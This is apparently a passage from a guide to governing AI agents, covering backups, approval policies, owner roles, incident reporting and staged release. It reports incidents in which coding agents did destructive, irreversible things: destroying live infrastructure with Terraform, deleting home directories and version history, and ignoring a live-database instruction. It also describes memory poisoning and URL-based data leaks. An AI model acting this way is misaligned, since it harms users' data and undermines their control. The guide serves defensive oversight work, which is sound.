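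Two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev had lost the live database of a course platform, with two and a half years of students' work, as he describes under the name alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. On February 26, Claude Code was removing duplicate cloud resources with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes infrastructure from a written description. The agent loaded an old file that described the live platform, then used Terraform to destroy everything in the file. This also deleted the automatic snapshots. Grigorev had no deletion protection and no independent backup. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he could not see and restored it after 24 hours. Both he and Crane recovered their data only because the provider held a copy that the agent could not reach.

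### How fast to recover and how much to lose

Recovery time is how long it takes to restore a service after a failure. Recovery point is how much recent data the failure may destroy, measured in time. With nightly backups, the recovery point is 24 hours, even if restoring the backup takes ten minutes.

The targets below are judgements, chosen to fit the availability required of each class:

| Class | Recovery time | Recovery point | Reason |
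| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 day | 24 hours | The owner can redo a day's work, and daily copies can run unattended |
| 2 | 1 working day | 4 hours | A day's loss would cost every member a day |
| 3 | 4 hours | 15 minutes | Two such failures use up most of the 8.76 hours a year that 99.9% allows |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 5 minutes, and no confirmed payment or decision | Outsiders may not know that they have to apply or pay again |
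| 5 | Immediate takeover by hand, and 1 day for the agent | No confirmed command | Operators must know the true state of the equipment |

If a benefits agency receives 100,000 applications a year, a 24-hour recovery point puts about 274 of them at risk, while a five-minute recovery point puts about one at risk. To lose nothing, a system has to save each change in two places before confirming it, which slows every change. It still needs a backup, because the second copy will usually repeat a deletion within seconds.

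Even Class 1 needs the daily backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Sebastien Guillemot had no daily backup and had to piece together most of his data from code history and session logs.

These targets assume that somebody notices the failure immediately. If an agent has been corrupting addresses for ten days, the last clean backup is ten days old, however often the team makes backups. Restoring it would erase ten days of everyone's work. It is usually better to use the audit trail to find the records the agent changed and correct only those. The team should also keep backups for longer than it usually takes to notice an error.

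### Restore drills

A team may not discover that a backup is incomplete or unreadable until it needs to restore from it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how a Swedish production lost a finished season because its backup system had also failed. The producers had to edit the raw footage again. Press sources blamed an AI agent and the broadcaster blamed "the human factor", but a working backup would have saved the season in either case.

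After his own data loss, Grigorev automated a nightly drill. An hour after each backup, a program builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table to check that the database works. The program then stops the new copy, so that he pays mostly for storage, and deletes the previous day's copy. The stopped copy can also quickly replace the live database if it fails, so a Class 4 service could use this method to meet a 30-minute target.

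A drill should compare totals and a sample of records with the originals as well as counting rows, because the row count can be right even when half the rows contain wrong values. The team should also measure how long it takes until users can work again, check the age of the newest record, and cancel a test booking to see whether the compensating actions work. It can hold these fuller drills as often as it rehearses the kill switch, and from Class 3 upwards it should add an automatic nightly restore.

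### What a rollback cannot repair

An agent can correct a wrong message, but the recipient may already have acted on it. After a data leak, a company can make a stolen password useless by replacing it, but it can't do the same for a patient's diagnosis. If an agent accepts a supplier's contract, deleting the company's copy does not cancel the agreement, and the supplier may refuse to release the company or demand a fee.

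Poisoned memory is harder to find. Suppose an attacker gets an agent to remember a false bank account for a supplier. Restoring an earlier model or instructions leaves the false entry in place, and deleting the entry does not recover payments already sent to that account. Restoring an old copy of the memory removes the entry, but also everything true that the agent has learned since. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect, such as a payment, to the records that justified it. The company could then look up the false entry and get a list of the payments to recover.

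A backup doesn't protect against an agent that can delete it. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* recounts a developer's claim, from a since-deleted Reddit post, that Claude Code erased 48,218 files and the local version history that could have restored them. At every risk class, at least one backup should require credentials that the agent does not have and cannot find. A hobbyist can use an external drive that is normally unplugged.

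A team may also be unable to restore an earlier version of the agent itself. Even if the team kept the old instructions and tools, the provider may have withdrawn the model they were used with. A team that has the hardware to run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone may download, can store its own copy. Otherwise it needs a second model that it has already tested with the agent, or a way to do the work without a model.

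### Checks before irreversible actions

When nobody can repair an action, the only useful control is one that works before it. A check is worth its cost if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *q* is the share of wrong actions the check catches, *L* is the loss that remains after any repair, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose 1 action in 100 is wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors at a cost of $1 per review. The review is worthwhile if a wrong action costs more than $125. For a misfiled document that takes $5 of work to restore, it saves four cents. For a leaked customer file that costs the company $50,000, it saves $400.

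Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy follows the same logic. An agent may act alone if the action changes nothing or if it can restore the earlier state exactly. If it can only compensate for the action, it needs approval or a budget agreed in advance. It must ask each time before taking an action that is hard to recover from, and it may never take an irreversible action on its own.

It is hard to know which actions can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools, classed 203 as able to have an effect, and rated 115 of those as irreversible. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels. A team should therefore test whether it can undo its own tools' actions instead of relying on published labels.

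Requiring approval before every change would also miss some leaks, because an agent can give data away while appearing only to read, for example by putting the data in a web address that it visits. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 29 in which they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. Requiring approval before every change would have paused 18 of those actions. Their own rule, which also requires approval before an agent contacts an unapproved destination after reading data, would have paused all 29. In 1,209 harmless runs, the simpler rule led to 1,895 approval requests, and theirs added only nine. A replay cannot show whether a person would have refused the actions.

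It is sometimes easier to make an action reversible for a while. A mail program can hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, and a storage service can hide deleted files for a week before erasing them. The agent must not be able to shorten the wait, and someone has to review the held messages and files before the time runs out.

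## Owners, approvals, escalation contacts and incident reports

A kill switch, a backup or a queue of held messages helps only if a particular person knows it is their job to act. Before an agent goes live, its organisation has to decide who is responsible for its results, who approves its risky actions, who monitors it and who may stop it.

### Four roles

The owner is accountable for the agent's results. They decide what the agent is for, accept the risk that remains after controls, and must remedy any harm the agent does. An approver decides whether a single action, such as a large refund, may go ahead. The operator on duty watches the running agent and responds to alerts. The stop authority may order the agent to stop even if the owner objects.

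In Class 1, one person holds all four roles. For example, someone who uses an assistant to sort their notes chooses the task, approves changes, notices mistakes and closes the program. This works because if they save time by being careless, they risk losing their own notes.

Once other people bear the harm, combining the roles becomes risky. An owner whose bonus depends on fast refunds has a reason to keep a doubtful agent running. An approver who also submits requests can approve a payment to a friend. Accountants have long dealt with this through separation of duties, which means that nobody can both request a payment and approve it. The split below is a judgement:

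| Role | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | The user | Team leader | Head of the service | Senior executive | Head of the body with the legal duty |
| Approver | The user | A member who did not make the request | Trained staff who did not build the agent | Qualified staff, two for the largest actions | Qualified operators, two for dangerous commands |
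| Operator on duty | The user | A member, in working hours | Engineers on a rota | Staff on call day and night | Control-room staff day and night |
| Stop authority | The user | Any member | The operator or the security team | As Class 3, plus a risk officer who does not report to the owner | As Class 4, plus an independent body |

Separating roles costs money. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one role around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and more to cover holidays. Staff who are on call at home cost less but respond more slowly.

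It can also lead everyone to assume that somebody else has checked. The World Economic Forum therefore recommends naming an owner for each of five decisions: setting the agent's role and scope, granting it authority, accepting the risk, supervising actions with serious consequences, and approving major changes. According to IMDA, PwC Singapore similarly divides the work on its report-drafting agents. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use, a technology risk team advises on controls, another team builds and monitors the agents, and the staff who use a draft must review it first.

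The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that providers of general-purpose AI models must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Many companies leave out assurance, which means checking that the other three work. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company that only uses agents doesn't have to follow the code, but its risk owners also can't do much without a budget or access to the logs.

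### What makes an escalation contact usable

An escalation contact is a named person or team who must be reached when an agent fails or meets a case it is not allowed to decide. A shared email address does not qualify if nobody reads it at night.

The entry needs a name and a deputy. The deputy adds little protection if both attend the same weekly meeting with their phones off.

The entry also needs the contact's hours of cover and response time. Outside those hours, the agent should do only work that is safe to leave unsupervised. The contact must have the authority to act. If an engineer has to wake a director before pausing an agent, the delay includes the director's response time as well as the engineer's.

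People outside the organisation also need a way to report harm. The customer who lost a place to the gym-booking agent probably had no way to find out that an agent was involved, let alone who owned it. Stanford requires an escalation path for agents of moderate risk and above, and a named on-call owner for agents that deal with outsiders.

These sample entries use invented names:

| | Class 1, notes assistant | Class 3, IT support agent | Class 4, benefits agent |
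| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact | Ana Ruiz, its owner | Ben Okafor, duty engineer this week | Carla Weiss, duty manager until 20:00, then David Lim |
| Deputy | None; the agent pauses if Ruiz does not answer | Mei Tan, next on the rota | The second duty manager, then the head of benefits |
| Hours | When Ruiz is awake; no changes at night | 7:00 to 22:00 on working days; status questions only at other times | Day and night, every day |
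| Response time | Same day | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Authority | Everything | Pause the agent, revoke its credentials and send its work to engineers | As Class 3, plus start the fallback service and call in the supplier |
| Route for outsiders | Ruiz's address at the foot of every message the agent sends | The security team's public address | Free phone line, web form and post; a person replies within one working day, or four hours in an emergency |

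The Class 3 and Class 4 response times are longer than the time allowed for stopping the faults in the earlier examples, so the program has to pause the agent first. The contact then decides what to do.

Escalation contacts go out of date when people change jobs or phone numbers. Someone should call each contact without warning, perhaps once a month, and record how long they take to answer. The organisation should also check how much work the contacts receive. If an AI agent handles 274 benefits applications a day and escalates 10% of them, and each escalated case takes 20 minutes, staff need about nine hours a day for those cases alone. Staff can work faster if the agent sends them the relevant facts, what it has already tried and when the applicant needs an answer.

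### Which actions should wait for approval

IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own limits, such as approving every purchase above $100. Stanford's list is more concrete: external communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, deployments and updates to official records.

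Either list could produce far too many approval requests if applied literally. Suppose an agent asks for 2,000 approvals a day and each takes 30 seconds. That is 16.7 hours of uninterrupted reading, or about five and a half hours for each of three reviewers. Thirty seconds is also short for a decision about someone's benefits. If only 100 actions needed approval, one person could spend three minutes on each and finish in five hours.

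One way to reduce the number of approvals is to let each one cover more than one action. In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reading a file needs no approval, approval to edit files lasts for one session, and approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. Permanent approvals are risky because a later command may resemble the approved one but do more. In IMDA's example, a developer has approved a command that fetches a web page, and CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if a later version also writes an unexpected file.

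Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, has a person approve limits instead of individual payments. Before each monthly payroll run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. The director makes one careful decision instead of many quick ones. However, the ceiling wouldn't catch an error such as the agent swapping two employees' salaries, because the total would stay the same.

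IMDA recommends that approval requests give a short description that makes the risk clear, rather than pages of logs. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, for example that a command will back up a database without modifying it. The approver should still ask who can read the backup, because it is a second copy of all the data. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that approvers give a written reason, which makes it harder to approve by reflex but also takes longer.

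### Whether approval works

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission requests. The figure comes from the company's own usage data and does not show how many requests users should have refused.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), an earlier Anthropic study of usage data, compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening, which is not necessarily less careful. The study could not show whether they caught more errors.

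Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, can measure errors because the researchers know the right answers. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

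Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experts. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

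Neither experiment involved approving an agent's actions, so the exact rates may not carry over. But an organisation should not assume that its approvers catch most errors. In the earlier example of a $1 review, if the catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, the review is worthwhile only when a wrong action costs more than $500, instead of $125.

The flight experiment also suggests that approvers may miss what an agent leaves out. X0PA, a recruitment software company, leaves shortlisting and final selection to people, and trains them to expect errors about candidates with unusual careers. A recruiter who looks only at the top of the agent's ranking would still miss a good candidate near the bottom, so approvers should also see a random sample of what the agent rejected.

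### Testing the approvers

IMDA recommends tracking review times and override rates (how often people reject or change an agent's actions). If either is very low, reviewers may be approving actions without looking at them. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If 1% of an agent's requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects 1% of all requests and a careless one rejects none. Even the perfect reviewer has a 13% chance of seeing 200 requests with no errors (0.99²⁰⁰), so 200 approvals in a row don't prove that a reviewer is careless. The override rate may also fall because the agent has improved. Very short review times are better evidence of carelessness, but long ones don't prove that a reviewer was careful, because they may include time away from the task.

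Planting errors is a better test. The team adds a few requests it knows are wrong, such as a refund to the wrong customer, and makes sure the payment system will block them even if someone approves them. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Pooling results across reviewers gives a better estimate for the whole process. The team should warn staff that such tests take place, and use the results to improve the requests and the workload before blaming anyone.

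If reviewers miss many planted errors, adding a second reviewer may not help, because each may rely on the other. Sending reviewers fewer requests or taking away the agent's authority for the action is often better. Dayos withholds that authority for its riskiest IT work.

### From the first alert to the report

Severity levels help staff decide quickly whom to call. A risk class describes the harm an agent could do, while a severity level describes what has happened. The gym-booking agent was Class 1 by its description, but it caused a Level 2 incident on this scale, which is again a judgement:

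| Level | What has happened | Example | Who responds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, near miss | A control prevented the harm | A permission check blocks a payment to the wrong account | The team, at its weekly review |
| 3, limited | Small harm inside the organisation that staff can repair | The agent sends 20 IT requests to the wrong team | The operator, the same day |
| 2, serious | Harm to outsiders, or an important service is down | Eligible people receive refusals | The operator at once, and the owner within an hour |
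| 1, critical | Danger to life or essential services, or severe harm that is spreading | Emergency calls go unanswered | The operator, the owner and the head of the organisation at once |

Staff who are unsure should choose the more serious level and lower it later, because a late call can leave applicants without money for rent, while an unnecessary one takes a few minutes of the owner's time.

Suppose an agency starts using a new benefits agent from an outside supplier early in 2028, when the EU's high-risk rules apply to it. In March, a change to its instructions makes it count some applicants' income twice:

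| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Monday, March 6, 9:00 | The new instructions go live. |
| Tuesday, 10:20 | A monitoring program alerts the operator. The agent has refused 24% of applicants since the change, compared with the usual 12%. |
| 10:25 | The operator opens a Level 3 incident and checks ten refusals. |
| 10:40 | Six are wrong. The operator raises the incident to Level 2, pauses the agent and calls the duty manager. |
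| 10:50 | The duty manager sends new applications to staff and informs the owner. |
| 11:30 | Engineers save a copy of the faulty version and its logs. |
| 15:00 | The audit trail lists 300 decisions and 72 refusals. Staff have rechecked the refusals and found 38 that were wrong. |
| 16:00 | The agency notifies the supplier, and staff start phoning the 38 applicants. |
| Wednesday | Corrected payments go out. Lawyers consider whether the supplier must report the incident. |
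| March 22 | The supplier's report is due, if the incident qualifies. |

The operator stopped the agent 20 minutes after the alert, but the alert came more than a day after the change. By Monday evening, the agent had decided roughly 100 applications. If it had refused 24 of them, the chance of that many refusals at the usual rate would have been less than 1 in 1,000. An hourly check could therefore have raised the alarm that evening and spared most of the applicants.

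The staff rechecked only refusals because the fault made incomes look too high. If they hadn't known the cause, they would also have needed to check some approvals. Afterwards, the agency should assign an owner and a date to each improvement, such as the hourly check.

### Legal deadlines for reports

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The table compares the Act's deadlines, taken from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, with those in NIS2 (the EU directive on cyber security in important sectors), DORA (the EU regulation on digital resilience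 in finance) and SB 53 (California's law on the most powerful AI models).

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |
| | | A death | 10 days after awareness |
| | | Any other serious incident | 15 days after awareness |
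| NIS2 | Organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services | A significant incident, such as severe disruption of a service | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report a month after the notification |
| DORA | Banks and other financial firms | A major incident involving their information technology | 4 hours after classing it as major, normally within 24 hours of awareness; an update within 72 hours of the first notice; final report a month after the update |
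| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models | A critical safety incident, such as loss of control that causes injury or death | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The AI Act's reporting periods are maximums. A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused it or probably did. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The first report may be incomplete.

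Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but it has little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028. The new dates are fixed, so Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension. The European Union left the text of Article 73 unchanged in its July 2026 amendment, but some reports now go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it uses, with exceptions.

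The periods for NIS2, DORA and SB 53 come from the rules as originally adopted, so a company should check for amendments and, for NIS2, the national law that puts the directive into effect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws. Under all three laws, an incident can be reportable even if no attacker was involved. For example, if an agent deletes an energy company's customer database by mistake, the company may have to report it under NIS2.

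One failure can trigger several reporting duties. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, notes that where NIS2 or DORA already requires a report, the AI Act's duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Nannini and colleagues point out that the company that built the agent may also have different duties from the company that built the model. It is best to decide in advance who reports what, because four hours at night is too little time to get legal advice.

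A deployer that delays telling its supplier about an incident can leave the supplier less time to report it. Under Article 73, the reporting period may start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so if the benefits agency waited ten days to tell its supplier, the supplier might have only five left. Deployers must inform the provider "immediately", which the Commission's draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announcement of that guidance included a reporting template, which a team can use to practise.

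Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is why the engineers in the example saved the faulty version first, though they could still pause the agent at once.

### Incidents near the threshold

The threshold for reporting an incident can be unclear. In 2026, OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the event does not obviously meet the Act's definition, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission did not say which article OpenAI had reported under or when the report arrived. Providers of the most powerful models have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without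 undue delay", with no fixed number of days.

Companies have a reason to interpret such definitions narrowly, because a report can look like an admission of wrongdoing. The EU's code of practice tries to reduce that fear by stating that it is not one. Hennis also points out that the code requires providers to consider near misses when they assess risks, although the Act does not mention them. Any organisation can do the same by logging Level 4 incidents, which take little effort to record and can show that a control is weakening before it fails.

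Filing a report may also lead to more questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. An organisation can answer such questions quickly only if it has recorded the location, the number of people affected and the corrective action for every incident, including those it decided not to report.

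## Release, change and retirement

An agent's owner has to decide when the agent may start real work, which changes need a new review, and when to shut it down permanently. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* divides an agent's life into five stages: development, pilot, production, deprecated and decommissioned. A pilot agent does a limited amount of real work under closer monitoring. A deprecated agent still runs, but nobody may connect anything new to it. AWS recommends written criteria and a required approver for each move between stages, so that an agent cannot advance just because nobody objected.

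### The Authorization Profile

The World Economic Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile is a document in which an organisation records what an agent may do in one workflow. It has seven sections, shown here for an invented refund agent:

| Section | Content | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, limits and owner | Handles refund requests; never changes prices |
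| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data and countries | Requests from German customers; the order database and the payment service |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions | May refund up to $50; must ask above that; may not change bank details |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The mechanism behind each limit | The payment service rejects refunds above $50 without a person's approval |
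| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results, and the results needed for more authority | Current tests; conditions for a $100 limit |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What has happened since release | Two near misses; new instructions on May 4 |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Approvals, review dates and triggers | Approved by the owner and the risk owner; next review in October |

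Developers already publish "cards" that describe what a model or agent can do. An agent card might list the ability to issue refunds of any size, while the profile limits this shop's agent to $50.

The team completes the profile in three phases, each with a gate:

1. In system design and assessment, the team writes sections A to C, plans the controls and tests, and classifies the risk. It designs the system before settling the classification, because the same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on its tools and memory. To pass the gate, every limit needs a planned technical control, and both the deployment owner and the risk owner must approve.
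2. In the "prepare and deploy" phase, the team builds the controls, tests the agent in a sandbox and trains its supervisors. The gate requires working controls, test results that meet the thresholds, live monitoring and recorded approvals. Staff must also be able to pause the agent and revoke its access without delay.
3. The last phase, "monitor and improve", continues until the agent retires. The team repeats the original tests at set intervals and records every important change as a new version of the profile.

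A team that fails a gate goes back to the earlier steps. Approval at the second gate is temporary. The owners must renew it at each scheduled review, and sooner if an incident occurs, the agent's behaviour drifts, or its scope, setting, tools, authority or risk tier changes.

The Forum developed the profile from workshops and interviews and calls it an early contribution. It does not report testing whether agents with a profile fail less often. The most useful part is probably the comparison of sections C and D, which shows which limits have no control enforcing them. Replit's coding agent had an instruction not to touch the live database, but a team filling in section D would have found no control enforcing it.

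### What a gate requires in each class

Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors, include a companion report on managing the risks of agents. It recommends release criteria that depend on the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its field and the range of things it can do. The World Economic Forum likewise lets organisations choose how detailed a profile to write according to risk. Neither uses the five classes, so the steps below are judgements:

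| Class | Evidence at the gate, besides test results | Who approves | First live stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The owner has listed what the agent may change and has tried pausing it | The owner | One folder or account |
| 2 | A one-page profile; a colleague has stopped the agent | The team leader | Two or three members, with drafts only |
| 3 | A full profile; a successful restore; contacts who answered a test call | The head of the service and a risk owner | One department and its most harmless requests |
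| 4 | As Class 3, plus a legal assessment and a staffed fallback service | As Class 3, plus a senior executive | A small share of cases, with a person checking each decision |
| 5 | As Class 4, plus proof that operators can run the function without the agent | The responsible body, and an independent one that can refuse | The agent recommends and operators act |

A hobbyist can pass the first gate in ten minutes. At Class 4, collecting the evidence may take months, so the team should agree on the thresholds before the work starts. Otherwise the time and money already spent on the agent become a reason to lower them.

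### Release in stages

IMDA recommends releasing an agent gradually, with limits at first on who uses it, which tools it has, and which systems it can affect. After testing the coding agents Windsurf and GitHub Copilot for common failures and attacks, GovTech limited the first phase of its rollout to its own employees, whom it could train, and to non-critical systems with less access to data. The agents could use only their built-in functions and could not connect to further tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools.

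During this phase, GovTech built a route from a sandbox to approved MCP tools, and a red team attacked the safeguards. The second phase was starting when IMDA published the case in mid-2026. It adds developers in other government agencies, then outside vendors and contractors. GovTech's own developers get the approved MCP tools first, starting with the design program Figma, so new users do not receive new tools on their first day. This makes it easier to tell whether an inexperienced user or an unfamiliar tool caused a problem.

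GovTech also learned from the first phase which controls were too cumbersome. Users had to approve so many commands that GovTech now lets them choose a sandbox in which the agent can run some commands without asking. It dropped a requirement for complicated software on each developer's computer. Such changes can improve safety, since people are more likely to avoid an approved route if it is slow. GovTech has not published how many faults the first phase caught, so other organisations can copy the order of its steps but cannot tell how well they worked.

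Trained users notice more errors, but they also write clearer requests, so an agent released to them first may make fewer errors than it will for everyone else. The first stage with ordinary users should therefore be small too.

### What a short trial can miss

The formula behind the sample sizes for testing also gives the chance that a fault appears at least once in a live trial, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

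| Fault rate | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 3,000 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 26% |

A fault that occurs in 1 of 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of not appearing in a trial of 1,000 tasks. Five people who each give the agent four tasks a day produce only 200 tasks in two working weeks, which leaves an 82% chance of missing the fault. A release stage should therefore end after a set number of tasks rather than a set number of days.

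These figures hold only if somebody notices the fault when it appears. If staff check a random tenth of the 1,000 tasks, and nobody else reports errors, their chance of finding the fault falls from 63% to about 10%.

Rare, severe faults are the hardest to find. Suppose 1 in 10,000 decisions by a benefits agent wrongly cuts off someone's income. The agency receives 274 applications a day and gives the agent a tenth of them for 30 days, or 822 in total. The trial has a 92% chance of missing this fault. At full volume, the agent would harm about ten people a year. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault once, the agency would have to continue the trial for about three years, and it would still find the fault only by harming someone. Some faults may have no chance of appearing, for example if they occur only at the end of the tax year and the trial is in May.

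Staged release is still worthwhile because it limits the damage from common faults. A fault that affects 1 in 100 applications would harm about eight people in this trial, compared with 1,000 in a year of full service. But a clean trial does not justify removing the controls on rare, severe harm, so a person should keep approving every decision that cuts off someone's income.

### Changes that need a new review

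An approval covers the agent that people tested, in the setting where they expected to use it. Six kinds of change can make it out of date:

| Change | Example | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The provider withdraws a version | The new model interprets the same instructions differently |
| Instructions | A developer adds "keep answers short" | The agent leaves out warnings |
| Tools | A calendar tool gains the ability to send invitations | The agent can contact outsiders |
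| Memory | The agent stores six months of complaints | It treats one customer's exception as a rule |
| Setting | The shop starts selling in another country | The agent applies the wrong refund law |
| Owner | The person who built the agent changes jobs | Nobody answers its alerts |

IMDA groups its suggested triggers into technical changes, changes in the environment, poor or unusual performance, and new legal requirements. It does not list a change of owner, but a new owner should read the profile and accept the remaining risk, because the old owner, who signed for that risk, can no longer act on it.

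Memory is hard to use as a trigger because it changes without anyone deciding to change it. Casper and Mindermann cite research by Shanghai AI Lab in which particular experiences made agents that learn from their own work less safe. A team can check for this by running the same tests every month with the agent's current memory and with an empty one. If the results differ, the memory needs a review.

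IMDA suggests three levels of review:

- A minor change, such as a refined prompt, gets a light review.
- A material change, such as a new model or more autonomy, gets a full governance review.
- A critical change, which affects high-stakes decisions, may require an immediate new risk assessment.

This saves effort, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic's instruction to make Claude Code less wordy would probably have counted as minor, yet it hurt the quality of the code the agent wrote. A team should ask which actions a change could affect. A one-sentence edit to a benefits agent's definition of income is critical, while an edit of the same length to its greeting is minor.

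Many teams may not treat instructions this carefully. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) cites a study of 2,303 instruction files for coding agents. The study found that the files change much as program settings do, but only 14.5% specify limits on security or governance. Teams should keep instructions under version control and have a second person review each edit, as they would with code. They should also compare each version with the last one that had a full review, because twenty minor edits could together transform an agent without any one of them triggering a closer look.

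Model developers sometimes change a model without announcing it. Casper and Mindermann recommend that developers tell their customers about material changes, so that customers can recheck that the agent is fit for its job. Until all developers do this reliably, unexpected test results should trigger a review even when nobody knows of a change.

### Earning more authority

A team can give more authority to an agent that works well. Under the World Economic Forum's profile, the team sets the conditions for this in advance in section E, and expands the agent's authority only if new evidence meets them and its live performance is stable. Casper and Mindermann also support relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable, though they note that governance has not kept up with this practice.

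Suppose the refund agent has paid 3,000 refunds of up to $50 without a serious error, and its owner wants to let it pay up to $5,000 alone. If the shop cannot recover a wrong refund, the $1 review from the earlier example, which catches 80% of errors, is worth its cost above these error rates:

| Refund | Review is worthwhile above | Clean refunds needed to rule that rate out |
| --- | --- | --- |
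| $50 | 1 error in 40 | 119 |
| $5,000 | 1 error in 4,000 | About 12,000 |

The record is more than long enough to stop reviewing $50 refunds, but it would be too short to stop reviewing $5,000 refunds even if every refund in it had been for $5,000.

None of the recorded refunds was large, so the record is even weaker evidence of how the agent would handle large ones. Large refunds may involve business contracts, several invoices or disputes that the agent has never handled. A higher limit also attracts fraudsters who would not bother with $50. The team should therefore keep a separate record for each kind of action and raise the limit in small steps.

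The agent can build a record on large refunds without paying them if it proposes a decision and a person makes the real one. For at least a sample of cases, the person should decide before seeing the proposal, because people who see a suggestion tend to follow it. If the shop handles only 500 large refunds a year, collecting 12,000 cases would take 24 years, so it should keep having a person review them.

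An agent should lose authority more easily than it gains it. Casper and Mindermann describe an AWS security framework in which an agent's autonomy falls automatically when the system detects a security event. The refund agent's limit could drop to zero after an unexplained payment and stay there until someone finds the cause.

### When a personal tool spreads

An agent can also gain authority without passing any gate. Suppose Mara, who works in sales, builds an assistant to sort her notes from customer calls:

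| Month | What happens | Class | Who could notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | It sorts Mara's notes | 1 | Mara |
| April | Three colleagues start sending it their notes | 2 | The team |
| June | It updates the customer database, and the company's sales forecast uses its summaries | 3 | The database administrator |
| September | It emails reminders to customers | 4 | The mail administrator, or a customer |

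Each step takes Mara a few minutes, and she never decides to run a public service. The World Economic Forum's signals for formal governance would first apply in June, when the assistant reaches a company system. A team can look for earlier signs, such as a second regular user, complaints when the agent is down, or an agent that keeps working while its owner is on vacation.

The best time to catch the change is when somebody requests access. The database administrator can ask for a profile before giving the assistant an account. This fails if the assistant logs in with Mara's password, because the administrator then sees only Mara's account. The problem seems common. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly tell AI agents from humans.

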